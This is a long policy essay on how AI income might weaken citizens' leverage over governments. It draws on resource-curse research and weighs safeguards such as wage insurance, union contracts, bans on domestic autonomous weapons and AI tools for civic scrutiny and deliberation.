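*The Intelligence Curse* proposes three remedies. The first is to avert catastrophe by building defences such as better computer security and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. This protects citizens' leverage indirectly, because a disaster caused by AI would give governments a reason to put the technology under central control. The second is to diffuse AI widely, so that people stay productive and no small group monopolises it. The third is to make institutions more democratic, for instance by reforming campaign finance and speeding up courts and legislatures so that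 they can still check a government that uses AI. Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* objects that the third remedy neglects citizens' assemblies.

Their first remedy puts them in conflict with many gradualists. Drago and Laine argue that pausing or locking down AI would require a dramatic concentration of power, which they consider the most likely trigger of the curse. *AI 2040*, for example, relies on the American and Chinese governments to hold back everyone's AI development for a decade. People's work would stay valuable for longer under such a plan, but they would have to trust a few officials with unusual control over AI in the meantime. Drago and Laine also want more time, and hope to gain it by steering inventors towards AI that needs human partners. This avoids the concentration of power but gives nobody the means to stop a company that builds AI that doesn't.

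### What oil did to democracy

When Drago and Laine's series appeared on LessWrong as *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader did not believe "the standard story of the resource curse". Political scientists have argued about that story for 25 years.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. He found at least limited support for three explanations. Oil states can keep people quiet with low taxes and favours, they can afford stronger security forces, and their growth does not bring the social changes that usually help democracy. AI income could plausibly have all three effects.

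Oil states may have had other reasons to be undemocratic, so Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own past, before they had oil. Their 2007 draft also compared Venezuela with neighbouring Colombia, which was similarly poor and authoritarian in 1917 but had almost no oil. The published version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found no link between dependence on resources and authoritarianism. In many versions of the analysis, resources seemed to help democracy.

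In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries contain little information about oil, since no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments across the developing world nationalised their oil or negotiated better contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, states with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, states without oil became democratic more than twice as often as states with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person are counted as oil states. Lall later filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and reached the same conclusion.

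In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Evidence that it destroys established democracies is much thinner. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2011) find that windfalls have no effect on the political system when they occur in democracies. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, overstates the analogy with oil states when it says that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

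Norway fits this pattern. It found oil in the late 1960s and now has a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905 and already had honest officials, working courts and critical media. But Norway is an imperfect model for AI, because its government still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to do nearly all the country's work. Its strong institutions survived the government becoming partly independent of its citizens, but nobody has tested whether such institutions would survive complete independence.

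A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), shows that citizens can regain leverage when oil production falls. It followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A country that lost its democracy to AI income could not count on regaining it this way, because AI income may not decline.

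### Building safeguards before the money arrives

These findings support building safeguards before AI income dominates. *Crisis without Collapse* describes voting rights, constitutional social rights and automatic welfare payments as ways to make a promise last after the threat that produced it has gone. By the same reasoning, citizens will get the best terms while their refusal can still do damage, and they should secure those terms through institutions that are hard to undo.

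The time available to build these safeguards could be short. Suppose taxes on AI supply 2% of a government's revenue and double every year, while its other revenue stays the same. Their share would pass Norway's 30% in the fifth year and Saudi Arabia's 75% in the eighth. In practice, other revenue would probably fall as people lost their jobs, which would bring both dates forward.

Andersen and Ross's work also raises a problem for the taxes and wealth funds that would finance an AI dividend. Oil did little measurable harm to democracy while foreign companies kept the profit, and the harm appeared once governments collected it. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. The timing is right, but the tax would give governments the kind of income that let oil rulers stop depending on their people. Leaving all the money with the companies is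 hardly safer, since they could use it to capture the state. A legislature can therefore tax AI with less risk if it has first set in law how the money will reach citizens and made courts and elections harder to tamper with.

### Paying employers to keep people

Amodei proposes wage insurance, which would pay people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. If an accountant who earned $80,000 found work at $50,000, the insurance would pay $30,000 a year. The United States ran a small version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference, up to a limit, for two years. In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers were more likely to be employed soon afterwards and earned more in the long run.

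Wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. This keeps people in the workforce, where they can still strike and pay taxes. But the difference grows if AI lowers wages in most occupations, and the insurance pays nothing to workers if AI takes the second job as well.

Amodei also suggests tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and says governments should readily accept the cost and inefficiency because AI will make the economy more productive. The cost could be large. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI system does the same work for $10,000, an employer who cares only about money needs an incentive of at least $50,000 a year to keep the employee. For ten million employees, that is $500 billion a year. As AI gets cheaper, the incentive needed approaches the whole wage. If AI also does the work better, the incentive has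 to be even larger.

A subsidised company that keeps its staff still has to compete with new companies that never hired anyone and with foreign rivals that automated years ago. The government can also subsidise hiring or tax imports, but each step makes the policy more expensive and gives companies more reason to lobby against it.

Protecting labour's share of income may reduce pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so technology that lowered the share would raise wages. The calculation assumes competitive markets, so it would be misleading if a few AI companies could set their own prices. If the estimate is right, protecting labour's share would keep people needed but could leave them poorer than automation would.

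### Union contracts

Unions can limit automation without waiting for a legislature. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts settled their pay in October 2024 but left automation for later. The contract they ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated equipment and requires employers to agree on staffing with the union before adding partly automated machines. This preserves the dockworkers' ability to threaten to close the ports by striking. Shippers and their customers face higher costs and slower terminals as a result.

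Video game performers won a different kind of protection in July 2025, after a strike of almost a year. Game companies must get a performer's consent before using AI to copy their voice or movements, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike. The right to suspend consent is especially useful because, without it, a studio could have kept making a game with copies of the people on strike, and the strike would have put little pressure on it. The right does less when a studio uses a synthetic voice that doesn't copy a particular person.

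In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at large private hospitals in New York City. The hospitals were able to bring in temporary nurses, but only at great expense. The agreements that ended the strike the next month raised pay and included safeguards on the hospitals' use of AI.

All three groups could bargain because employers still needed them. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and union contracts expire. The dockworkers' contract runs out in September 2030, the year superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario without a slowdown. By then, automated ports abroad will have had more time to improve, and game studios may be able to hire fewer performers. A union that wants to keep its leverage might do better to trade some of its next pay rise for a longer contract.

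### AI that people work with or own

Drago and Laine would rather change the technology. They want developers to build tools that supply information, advice or particular skills while a person directs the work. For example, a small manufacturer could adapt a model to its own machines and to what its engineers know about them. The engineers would keep their leverage because the model would be worth less without them.

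This approach costs a company whatever it could have saved by automating the whole job. Customers will pay for a human partner only while the pair does better than AI alone, and Drago and Laine admit that the approach will not last forever and may mainly reward the most talented. If only a few thousand people can still improve on AI, governments have a reason to look for talent in every school, but only those few thousand have leverage. In programming, the approach has already proved short-lived. In 2025 Drago and Laine cited the maker of a coding tool that kept the programmer firmly in charge as the fastest-growing AI start-up, and within about a year AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

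Diffusion also means spreading ownership of AI. If people can run capable AI on computers they control, no company can cut them off or raise the price without losing customers. Drago and Laine imagine each person owning AI agents that use that person's knowledge and taste to earn money. The state would tax the person's income instead of the agents' activities, so it would still depend on its citizens for revenue. But it would truly depend on them only if the agents earned less without their owners. Otherwise the state could tax the agents directly without losing revenue.

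Open AI models also help people with bad intentions, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is why Drago and Laine put defences first. Competition is also a threat, because a company with a far larger data centre may run better AI than any household can. Whether this matters depends on how much the extra intelligence is worth. A good free model may be as useful as the best one for filling in a tax form, but in financial trading the owner of a slightly better system may take nearly all the profit.

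*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for a way to give people economic leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. For instance, if every citizen held a digital key needed to run a small share of a country's AI chips, millions of people could stop a large part of the economy by refusing to use their keys. But a government or a chip maker could build in a way to bypass the keys, and poorer people would be tempted to sell theirs.

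### Keeping people in the police and the army

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Special forces did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and his army, under new commanders, took a leading part in the assault on the city. Still, rulers who depend on human soldiers have to worry about refusal, and the automated army that Amodei fears would remove that worry.

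A rule that keeps people in military and police forces preserves this leverage only if it keeps enough of them. A government that needs 200,000 soldiers to control its cities has to rely on people with many different loyalties and with relatives among the protesters, while one that needs only 500 drone operators can choose the most obedient. Requiring a human to approve each strike would satisfy most definitions of human control, but the ruler would still have very few people to persuade. A better rule would set a minimum number of people and divide control of the weapons among units with separate commanders.

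Human staffing costs money and, in a war, gets people killed. Military competition also puts more pressure on this measure than on any other. If a rival's autonomous weapons react faster than human soldiers, generals will ask for such weapons too, and a country that refuses to use them may lose. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies.

He would therefore ban their use at home, by the police as well as the army. American law already limits what soldiers may do inside the country. The ban is probably the most attractive of the measures that protect citizens' leverage. Democracies would give up little, because they already police their cities without such weapons, and a country does not fall behind its rivals by keeping human police officers.

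The ban's weakness is that the government most likely to break it is also responsible for enforcing it. That government would still have the weapons for use against foreign enemies. An outside panel with an off switch, as Amodei suggests, would make the ban harder to break, and so would storing the weapons far from cities under commanders whom no single politician can dismiss. The ban also doesn't address surveillance. If AI can identify the organisers of a protest a week in advance, a small, loyal police force can arrest them at home, and the government doesn't need soldiers to confront a crowd. Amodei would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, which would remove one source of data for this surveillance.

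### Are protected jobs a disguised benefit?

An economist could object that most of this only hides a transfer of money. If a lift works without an operator, paying someone to press the buttons amounts to giving them a benefit and making them work set hours for it. When the operator goes on strike, the passengers press the buttons themselves. It would be cheaper and more honest to automate the lift and send the operator a cheque without requiring any work.

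The objection is largely right about retention subsidies. If the subsidised staff strike, the employer can switch to the AI and lose only the subsidy, so the workers' leverage is at most the amount the government chooses to pay. Subsidies don't give workers lasting power, but they can still be worth having for a few years because they slow job losses while people organise and legislatures act.

A legal requirement works differently because it prevents people from being replaced. In most American trials for serious crimes, the state cannot convict anyone unless twelve citizens agree. Jurors produce almost nothing of economic value, and AI might one day weigh evidence more accurately and for less money, but jurors still have power because a conviction without them is invalid. The dockworkers' ban on fully automated cranes has a similar effect, though it mainly protects their own pay, and buyers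 of imported goods help cover the cost.

This kind of leverage depends on courts and officials to enforce it, and a government that no longer needed people could eventually ignore those courts and officials. This is a reason to keep people in jobs where they would notice such an attempt and could obstruct it. A government with a limited budget for protecting human jobs would preserve more of its citizens' leverage by protecting jobs in the army, courts and tax offices than jobs in call centres.

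## AI tools that help citizens oversee government

Soldiers and officials may notice an abuse of power because they work inside the government. Most citizens have to learn of it from public records, which few of them have the time or training to read. AI reads quickly and cheaply, and developers have used this to build four kinds of tool. Scrutiny tools search budgets, contracts, bills and votes for things that look wrong. Deliberation tools find statements that a divided group can accept. AI delegates each speak for one person, and advice tools help people contest official decisions.

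These tools mainly strengthen explicit influence, so their value depends on whether officials still have to respond.

### Searching the public record

Massachusetts legislators file more than 6,000 bills in an average year, more than any resident could follow. MAPLE, a nonprofit website, uses AI to summarise bills and label their topics, so that a tenant can find housing bills and send legislators written testimony. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, describes MAPLE and Chatico, a chatbot that lets people in Bogotá report corruption over WhatsApp.

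The California nonprofit newsroom CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database that combines transcripts of hearings with votes and campaign donations. In 2024, CalMatters reporters used it to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time. Legislators often let a bill die by not voting, so constituents can find no vote against it.

Tools that check spending mostly look for outliers. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers began to build Rosie, a program that checks the expense claims of members of the lower house. It flags claims such as unusually expensive meals, or purchases on one day in places too far apart for one person to have visited. Rosie posted its findings on Twitter with a request for the public to help check them. Some politicians repaid money, but the volunteers could not force the others to. Brazil's federal audit court uses a similar program, Alice, to scan new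 government tenders and alert its auditors. The court can suspend a tender before anyone spends the money.

If a program flags a contract as possibly corrupt, that is only a reason to look more closely. Suppose 1% of 100,000 contracts are corrupt, and the program flags 90% of the corrupt ones and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 corrupt contracts and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged contracts would be honest. Someone would still have to examine nearly 6,000 files, and a newspaper that published the whole list would accuse thousands of innocent suppliers.

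### How the Habermas Machine drafts a shared statement

The best-known deliberation tool is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

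Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the members rank those.

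Counting members' full rankings, rather than only their favourites, can favour a compromise. Suppose two of five members want votes at 16 now, two want to keep the voting age at 18, and one wants to start with local elections. If only favourites counted, the local-elections draft would come last. But the other four members all rank it second, so it beats each rival by three votes to two and wins. If three members shared a favourite, that draft would win whatever the other two thought, so those two would have to rely on the criticism stage.

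The researchers tested the machine on 5,734 people in Britain. To compare it with human mediators, they put 439 people into 75 groups and trained one member of each to write group statements, paying that person a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is little evidence of how the machine would compare with a skilled professional.

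Other groups went through the criticism stage, and their members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. Agreement within these groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total and had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the criticisms gave minorities more say.

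The team also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Over three one-hour sessions in 2023, opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. Expert evidence is a large part of an ordinary citizens' assembly, but these participants heard none. The machine also cannot check whether an opinion rests on a false claim.

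Critics doubt that this is deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that a high ranking shows that people are satisfied with a statement, not that they have taken in one another's reasons. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants never talk to each other. A commentary in Communications of the ACM raises the concern that people who think the machine is neutral will question its statements less, and that it could become a "consensus machine". The experiment partly answers the first criticism, since participants' own positions changed as well as their rankings. But in about 60% of rounds participants reported no change of view.

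In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute the popularity of the statements mainly to the simulated election. The election also makes the machine easier to hold to a standard than a chatbot that simply writes a summary, because the designers have to choose a rule for combining the rankings. Outsiders can argue about that rule, and a city could pick one that gives minorities more weight. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that AI summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions.

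### What governments did with the results

Bowling Green, Kentucky, hosted one of the largest trials so far outside a laboratory. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents posted about 4,000 ideas for the area's next 25 years and cast more than a million votes on them, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). They voted using Polis, open-source software that groups people by how they vote and shows where the groups agree. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

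Eight groups of local volunteers then compared the results with their own ideas, and in April 2026 the county received a plan with nine priorities. One is to develop the riverfront and build a larger convention centre, and another is to tell the area's story with "oneness". The plan is a list of recommendations, and its priorities are so broad that a resident could hardly tell whether the vote had changed any of them. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* observes that the hard part for local governments is usually turning views into something they can act on. In Bowling Green, AI shortened the reading, but people with their own priorities still had to turn residents' views into a plan.

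California's state-run website, Engaged California, is a better test of what governments do with citizens' input than of AI. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, more than 900 people affected by them weighed 19 options for the recovery. According to the article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?*, their plan is now shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and permits. The programme's director co-wrote the article, though, and officials might have taken some of these steps anyway. *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, from the California Office of Data and Innovation, makes the weaker claim that the priorities will "inform and guide" officials.

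In May 2026 California's digital democracy site opened its first statewide discussion, on AI and jobs. A smaller representative group was to meet for live discussions later in the year, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026). An executive order directs state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves them to decide what is practicable. A California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill notes that officials created the process administratively. A later governor could therefore drop it without a legislative vote, and Gavin Newsom, who launched it, leaves office in January 2027.

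Taiwan offers the clearest case of a government acting on the results of an AI-assisted public discussion. In March 2024, 450 citizens met online for an afternoon to discuss how to regulate harmful online content. AI transcribed the discussions live and encouraged quiet people to speak. The citizens' recommendations became law, according to the Fabian Society, a British think tank. Ministers already wanted to act on the problem, and the platforms that would bear the cost were mostly foreign, so the assembly may have met unusually little resistance.

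Assemblies without AI have a mixed record as well. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says that France has implemented more than 60% of the 149 proposals from its 2019–2020 climate convention. But in early 2021, the convention's members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. How successful the convention looks depends largely on whether proposals that ministers weakened still count as implemented.

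### Delegates that speak while their owners are away

AI delegates are meant to let citizens take part in many online assemblies, even if they don't have time to attend one themselves. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where each user's agent interviews them, stores a profile of their views and then joins discussions without them. In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may propose one of its own. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points to something the agent did that may have misrepresented them.

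By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Opinions were more alike when agents wrote from the stored profile alone than when they first interviewed their users on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same four words. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 of the compared opinions came from interviews, but the difference suggests that the language model's default position on a topic can displace the user's view.

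Users were supposed to catch such errors, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents the site hosted had ever revised an opinion. Correcting a profile affected only future discussions and left the agent's earlier opinions unchanged, so owners of more active agents would have more to correct.

Low and colleagues suggest asking users for corrections while they are already on the site, and storing profiles in separate pieces that the system can trace to each opinion. Interviewing users before every important discussion would probably help more, but it would take up the time the agent was meant to save. Users of Habermolt lose nothing if an agent misrepresents them, but in a real consultation, a council could report that 10,000 residents had taken part when the opinions had come mostly from one company's language model.

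### AI as capable as the government's

Existing advice tools have a mixed record. DoNotPay started in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people appeal parking tickets, and later advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that made the company pay $193,000 and stop claiming, without evidence, that its service matched a human lawyer. The commission said the company had never tested this claim. General chatbots have improved greatly since then and many people use them to draft appeals, but courts have penalised people who filed documents citing cases that AI had invented.

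Amodei proposed in June 2026 that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a fine or a lawsuit, should have access to AI "at least as capable" as what the government may use in that action. Otherwise, he argues, the government would have an unfair advantage that would undermine people's legal rights. He names three parts of American law that could be used to establish the rule: the Administrative Procedure Act, the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer. He does not say how anyone would enforce the rule.

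The three legal routes differ in scope. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal prosecutions, so it would not help someone whom an agency accuses of claiming too much in benefits. The Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies but not states or cities. It lets people bring a lawyer when an agency orders them to appear, but does not provide one. Due process applies most broadly, and courts decide what it requires by weighing what the person could lose, how many errors a safeguard would prevent, and what it would cost the government. The cost factor should favor AI advice, since running another copy of a program is far cheaper than hiring another lawyer.

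A 2011 Supreme Court decision gives some idea of how judges might reason. The court held that a father facing jail over unpaid child support had no automatic right to a publicly funded lawyer, partly because the mother had no lawyer either. Under Amodei's rule the other side would be a government with powerful AI, so the same concern for balance would favour the citizen. Judges could take many years to extend the constitution, but a statute could settle the matter sooner.

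Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to search a woman's bank records and concludes that she owes $6,000. Even with the same language model, she would be at a disadvantage, because the agency also has her file, records of thousands of similar cases and enough computing power to run the model for hours. To challenge the agency on equal terms, she would need all the evidence against her, any similar cases decided in the claimant's favor and comparable computing power. She would also need confidentiality, because what she tells a commercial chatbot may not be legally protected as a conversation with a lawyer would be.

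A workable rule would first require the agency to record which AI system it used and how. An independent legal aid office could then offer a person disputing a debt to the agency a system of the same standard, after testing both systems on old cases with known outcomes. If the agency could not show that the person had received the offer, the tribunal would cancel the debt. American courts already exclude some evidence that police obtained illegally. Both penalties apply within the case itself, so nobody has to persuade a prosecutor to act against the government.

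Some government systems may be too dangerous or too secret to share. Amodei's wording allows for this, because it refers to what the government is *allowed* to use in a particular case. A legislature could meet the standard by barring agencies from using restricted models against people who lack access to them. Such a ban is easier to check than a promise of equal help, though tax and fraud investigators would object that it limits their work.

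Better advice would also bring many more appeals:

*wrong refusals corrected = wrong refusals × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed*

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and 10,000 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of people appeal, as Cigna expected of its patients, and half of those with good cases win, appeals correct 250 errors. If AI advice raises the appeal rate to 40% and the success rate for good cases to 60%, appeals correct 2,400. But people whose claims were rightly refused may appeal just as often, which would raise the total from 5,000 appeals to 40,000. Without more staff, the appeals office would fall years behind or use AI to decide the appeals. A right to AI advice therefore needs to come with funding for human hearings if people are to keep a right of appeal to a human.

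### Machine-written crowds

AI tools that help citizens write to the government can also generate large numbers of comments from invented people. People faked comments on a large scale even before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and a single student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators could identify many of the fakes by their repeated wording, but language models can now word each comment differently.

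An attacker may not need to submit many comments if an AI system reads them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) finds that planted text can divert AI-written consensus statements, especially when opinion is evenly divided, and that models that reason before answering resist this better.

The OECD lists AI moderation among the remedies, but a filter for machine-written text would also reject people who used AI to express themselves in a second language. Identity checks limit each person to one submission, but they also let the government identify its critics. Random selection works better where a government mainly wants to know what people think. If officials invite 100 people chosen by lot, a lobby that can write a million letters gains no extra seats. Random selection is less useful for open consultations, which are partly meant to let anyone raise a problem that officials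 have overlooked.

### Tools that can change their users' minds

AI tools that explain politics to citizens can also persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models that had been instructed to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

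The researchers had worried that the largest models would give powerful actors an advantage. The importance of extra training only partly eases that worry, because it means smaller groups can build persuasive systems too. In other experiments from 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points on a 100-point scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models directly with standard campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

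Participants in such experiments have agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to do so. This is much less of an obstacle for the tools in this section, because someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax bill has already started the conversation and wants to believe the answer. A deliberation tool with a slight slant could affect a whole group. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies AI that edits the messages people send each other, and shows how the AI's bias can grow as people respond and form opinions together.

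The Habermas Machine's designers tested whether a slant in its statements explained the shifts in opinion and found no evidence that it did. A city that buys such a tool would have to repeat the test, because the supplier may change the model. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represented them. An organiser could also publish the original opinions, with names removed, so that a newspaper or an opposition party could run them through a different model. If models from two competing companies produced very different statements, the city would know that the choice of model had partly shaped them.

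### Who takes part, and who owns the tools

About 5% of the county's population took part in Bowling Green's online conversation, and these were people willing to spend time on a website about local planning. AI can remove some barriers to taking part. New York City's participation site translates automatically for residents who don't read English, and Lugano in Switzerland used AI to transcribe and analyse about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles, many of them spoken. But AI can also discourage people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described various tasks in a public discussion to 1,850 Germans and varied whether a human or an AI would do them. People were less willing to join when AI would do the tasks, and expected a worse discussion.

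People who saw benefits in AI were less reluctant, while those who feared its risks were more reluctant. The researchers call this a new divide because it does not follow the familiar divides of education and income. A consultation about AI that runs on AI could therefore lose many of the people who object to AI most strongly. Offering the same discussion with a human facilitator would help, but it would cost more, and the organisers would have to give both versions equal weight. Money matters more for advice tools, since a company can pay for better models and more computing time than a tenant can. This is one reason to fund AI advice publicly instead of leaving people to buy it.

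Most of these tools depend on AI companies, which citizens also need to oversee. Google built the Habermas Machine and the software that summarised Bowling Green's votes. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed that programme, found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and encouraged forms of participation from outside the industry. A company can gain from its position without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to fund or withdrawing a model that a watchdog relies on.

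Vergne, who wants standing citizens' assemblies to oversee AI, would give their members open-source assistants that they could audit. Open software keeps a supplier from switching the tool off, but somebody still has to pay for the computers and the people who can read the code. A publicly funded body could do this if it were independent of ministers. Otherwise citizens would depend on the government they were trying to oversee instead of on the companies.

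### From exposure to sanction

A better scrutiny tool raises the chance that someone discovers misconduct. A dishonest official also cares about what happens next:

*expected cost of misconduct = chance of exposure × chance that exposure leads to a penalty × size of the penalty*

Suppose a tool raises the chance that misconduct is exposed from 5% to 50%, and one exposed official in five has to pay $200,000. An official's expected penalty for misconduct rises from $2,000 to $20,000. If the government then weakens its prosecutors so that only one exposed official in fifty pays, the expected penalty falls back to $2,000 and deters no more corruption than it did before the tool, even though citizens find out about ten times as much of it.

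Brazil provides unusually good evidence on this. From 2003, the federal government audited how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan showed in 2008 that published audits hurt corrupt mayors at the next election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. In 2018, with Eric Avis, they found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal action and other consequences outside elections. Information alone often does less. In 2019, Thad Dunning and colleagues reported on coordinated field experiments that gave voters in several countries information about their politicians' performance. On average, they found no effect on how people voted.

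The OECD similarly concludes that AI cannot fix a public consultation that is disconnected from government decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. If AI makes consultations cheaper to run, governments may hold more of them and still ignore the results.

Legislatures can help make governments respond to citizens' assemblies and scrutiny tools. In Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, and governments may have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion followed an assembly's recommendation, and two-thirds of voters approved the change. A law could also require an independent auditor to examine every serious flag from a scrutiny tool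 within a fixed period, suspend payments if the explanation was inadequate, and publish the result. It could let citizens go to court if the auditor did nothing. Investigating the many false alarms would be expensive, so the law would need to cover only flags involving more than a set amount of money.

In a country with independent courts and real elections, these tools can restore some influence to citizens. The advice tools look most promising because a successful appeal obliges the government to change a decision, whereas the government can ignore a consensus statement. Deliberation tools might help less directly. People are more willing to strike or protest when they know that others agree with them, and a Polis vote can show them that thousands do. But this increases their bargaining leverage only if they still have something to withhold, such as their labor.

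Where courts and elections no longer constrain a government, the same tools may help it more than they help its citizens. A ruler who reads a million honest comments learns which policies anger people, how many are angry, and in which districts. The ruler can use this information to govern better, or to identify organisers before they make contact with each other.

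## Whether extra time is used or wasted

Each of the four safeguards requires slow work, such as drafting statutes, training reviewers, setting up a fund or bargaining over a contract. A slower transition to advanced AI would allow more time for this work, but people might not use the extra time. If the danger does not feel pressing, they could become complacent and fail to prepare, leaving society at the end of a ten-year slowdown with much the same institutions as at the start.

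### What the time is supposed to be for

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had almost no examples of those dangers to study. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of that time about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He also wants more time for public deliberation about how society uses AI, but he says much less about that.

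His argument about 2023 is convincing for alignment but much weaker for institutions. A legislator who wants to require human review, or a union that wants a say in automation, does not have to experiment on a powerful model first. Extra years would have helped them in 2023, perhaps more than they would now.

David Krueger, who suggested a right to appeal important decisions to a human, finds that people usually ask what technical research a pause would allow, but he cares more about changing how societies make decisions. He wants the collective interest, rather than competition between companies, to set the pace of AI. He also thinks a pause need not wait for a plan, just as people put out a house fire before discussing what to do with the kitchen.

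The comparison with a fire overlooks that a pause lasts only as long as governments and companies keep giving up something they want, whereas a fire stays out once firefighters have extinguished it. If nobody has agreed what the time is for, opponents can keep saying that the pause is achieving nothing. Krueger also expects the public to need a while to learn enough about AI to take part, so without a plan, the first year or more of a pause might go to groundwork before the main preparation could begin.

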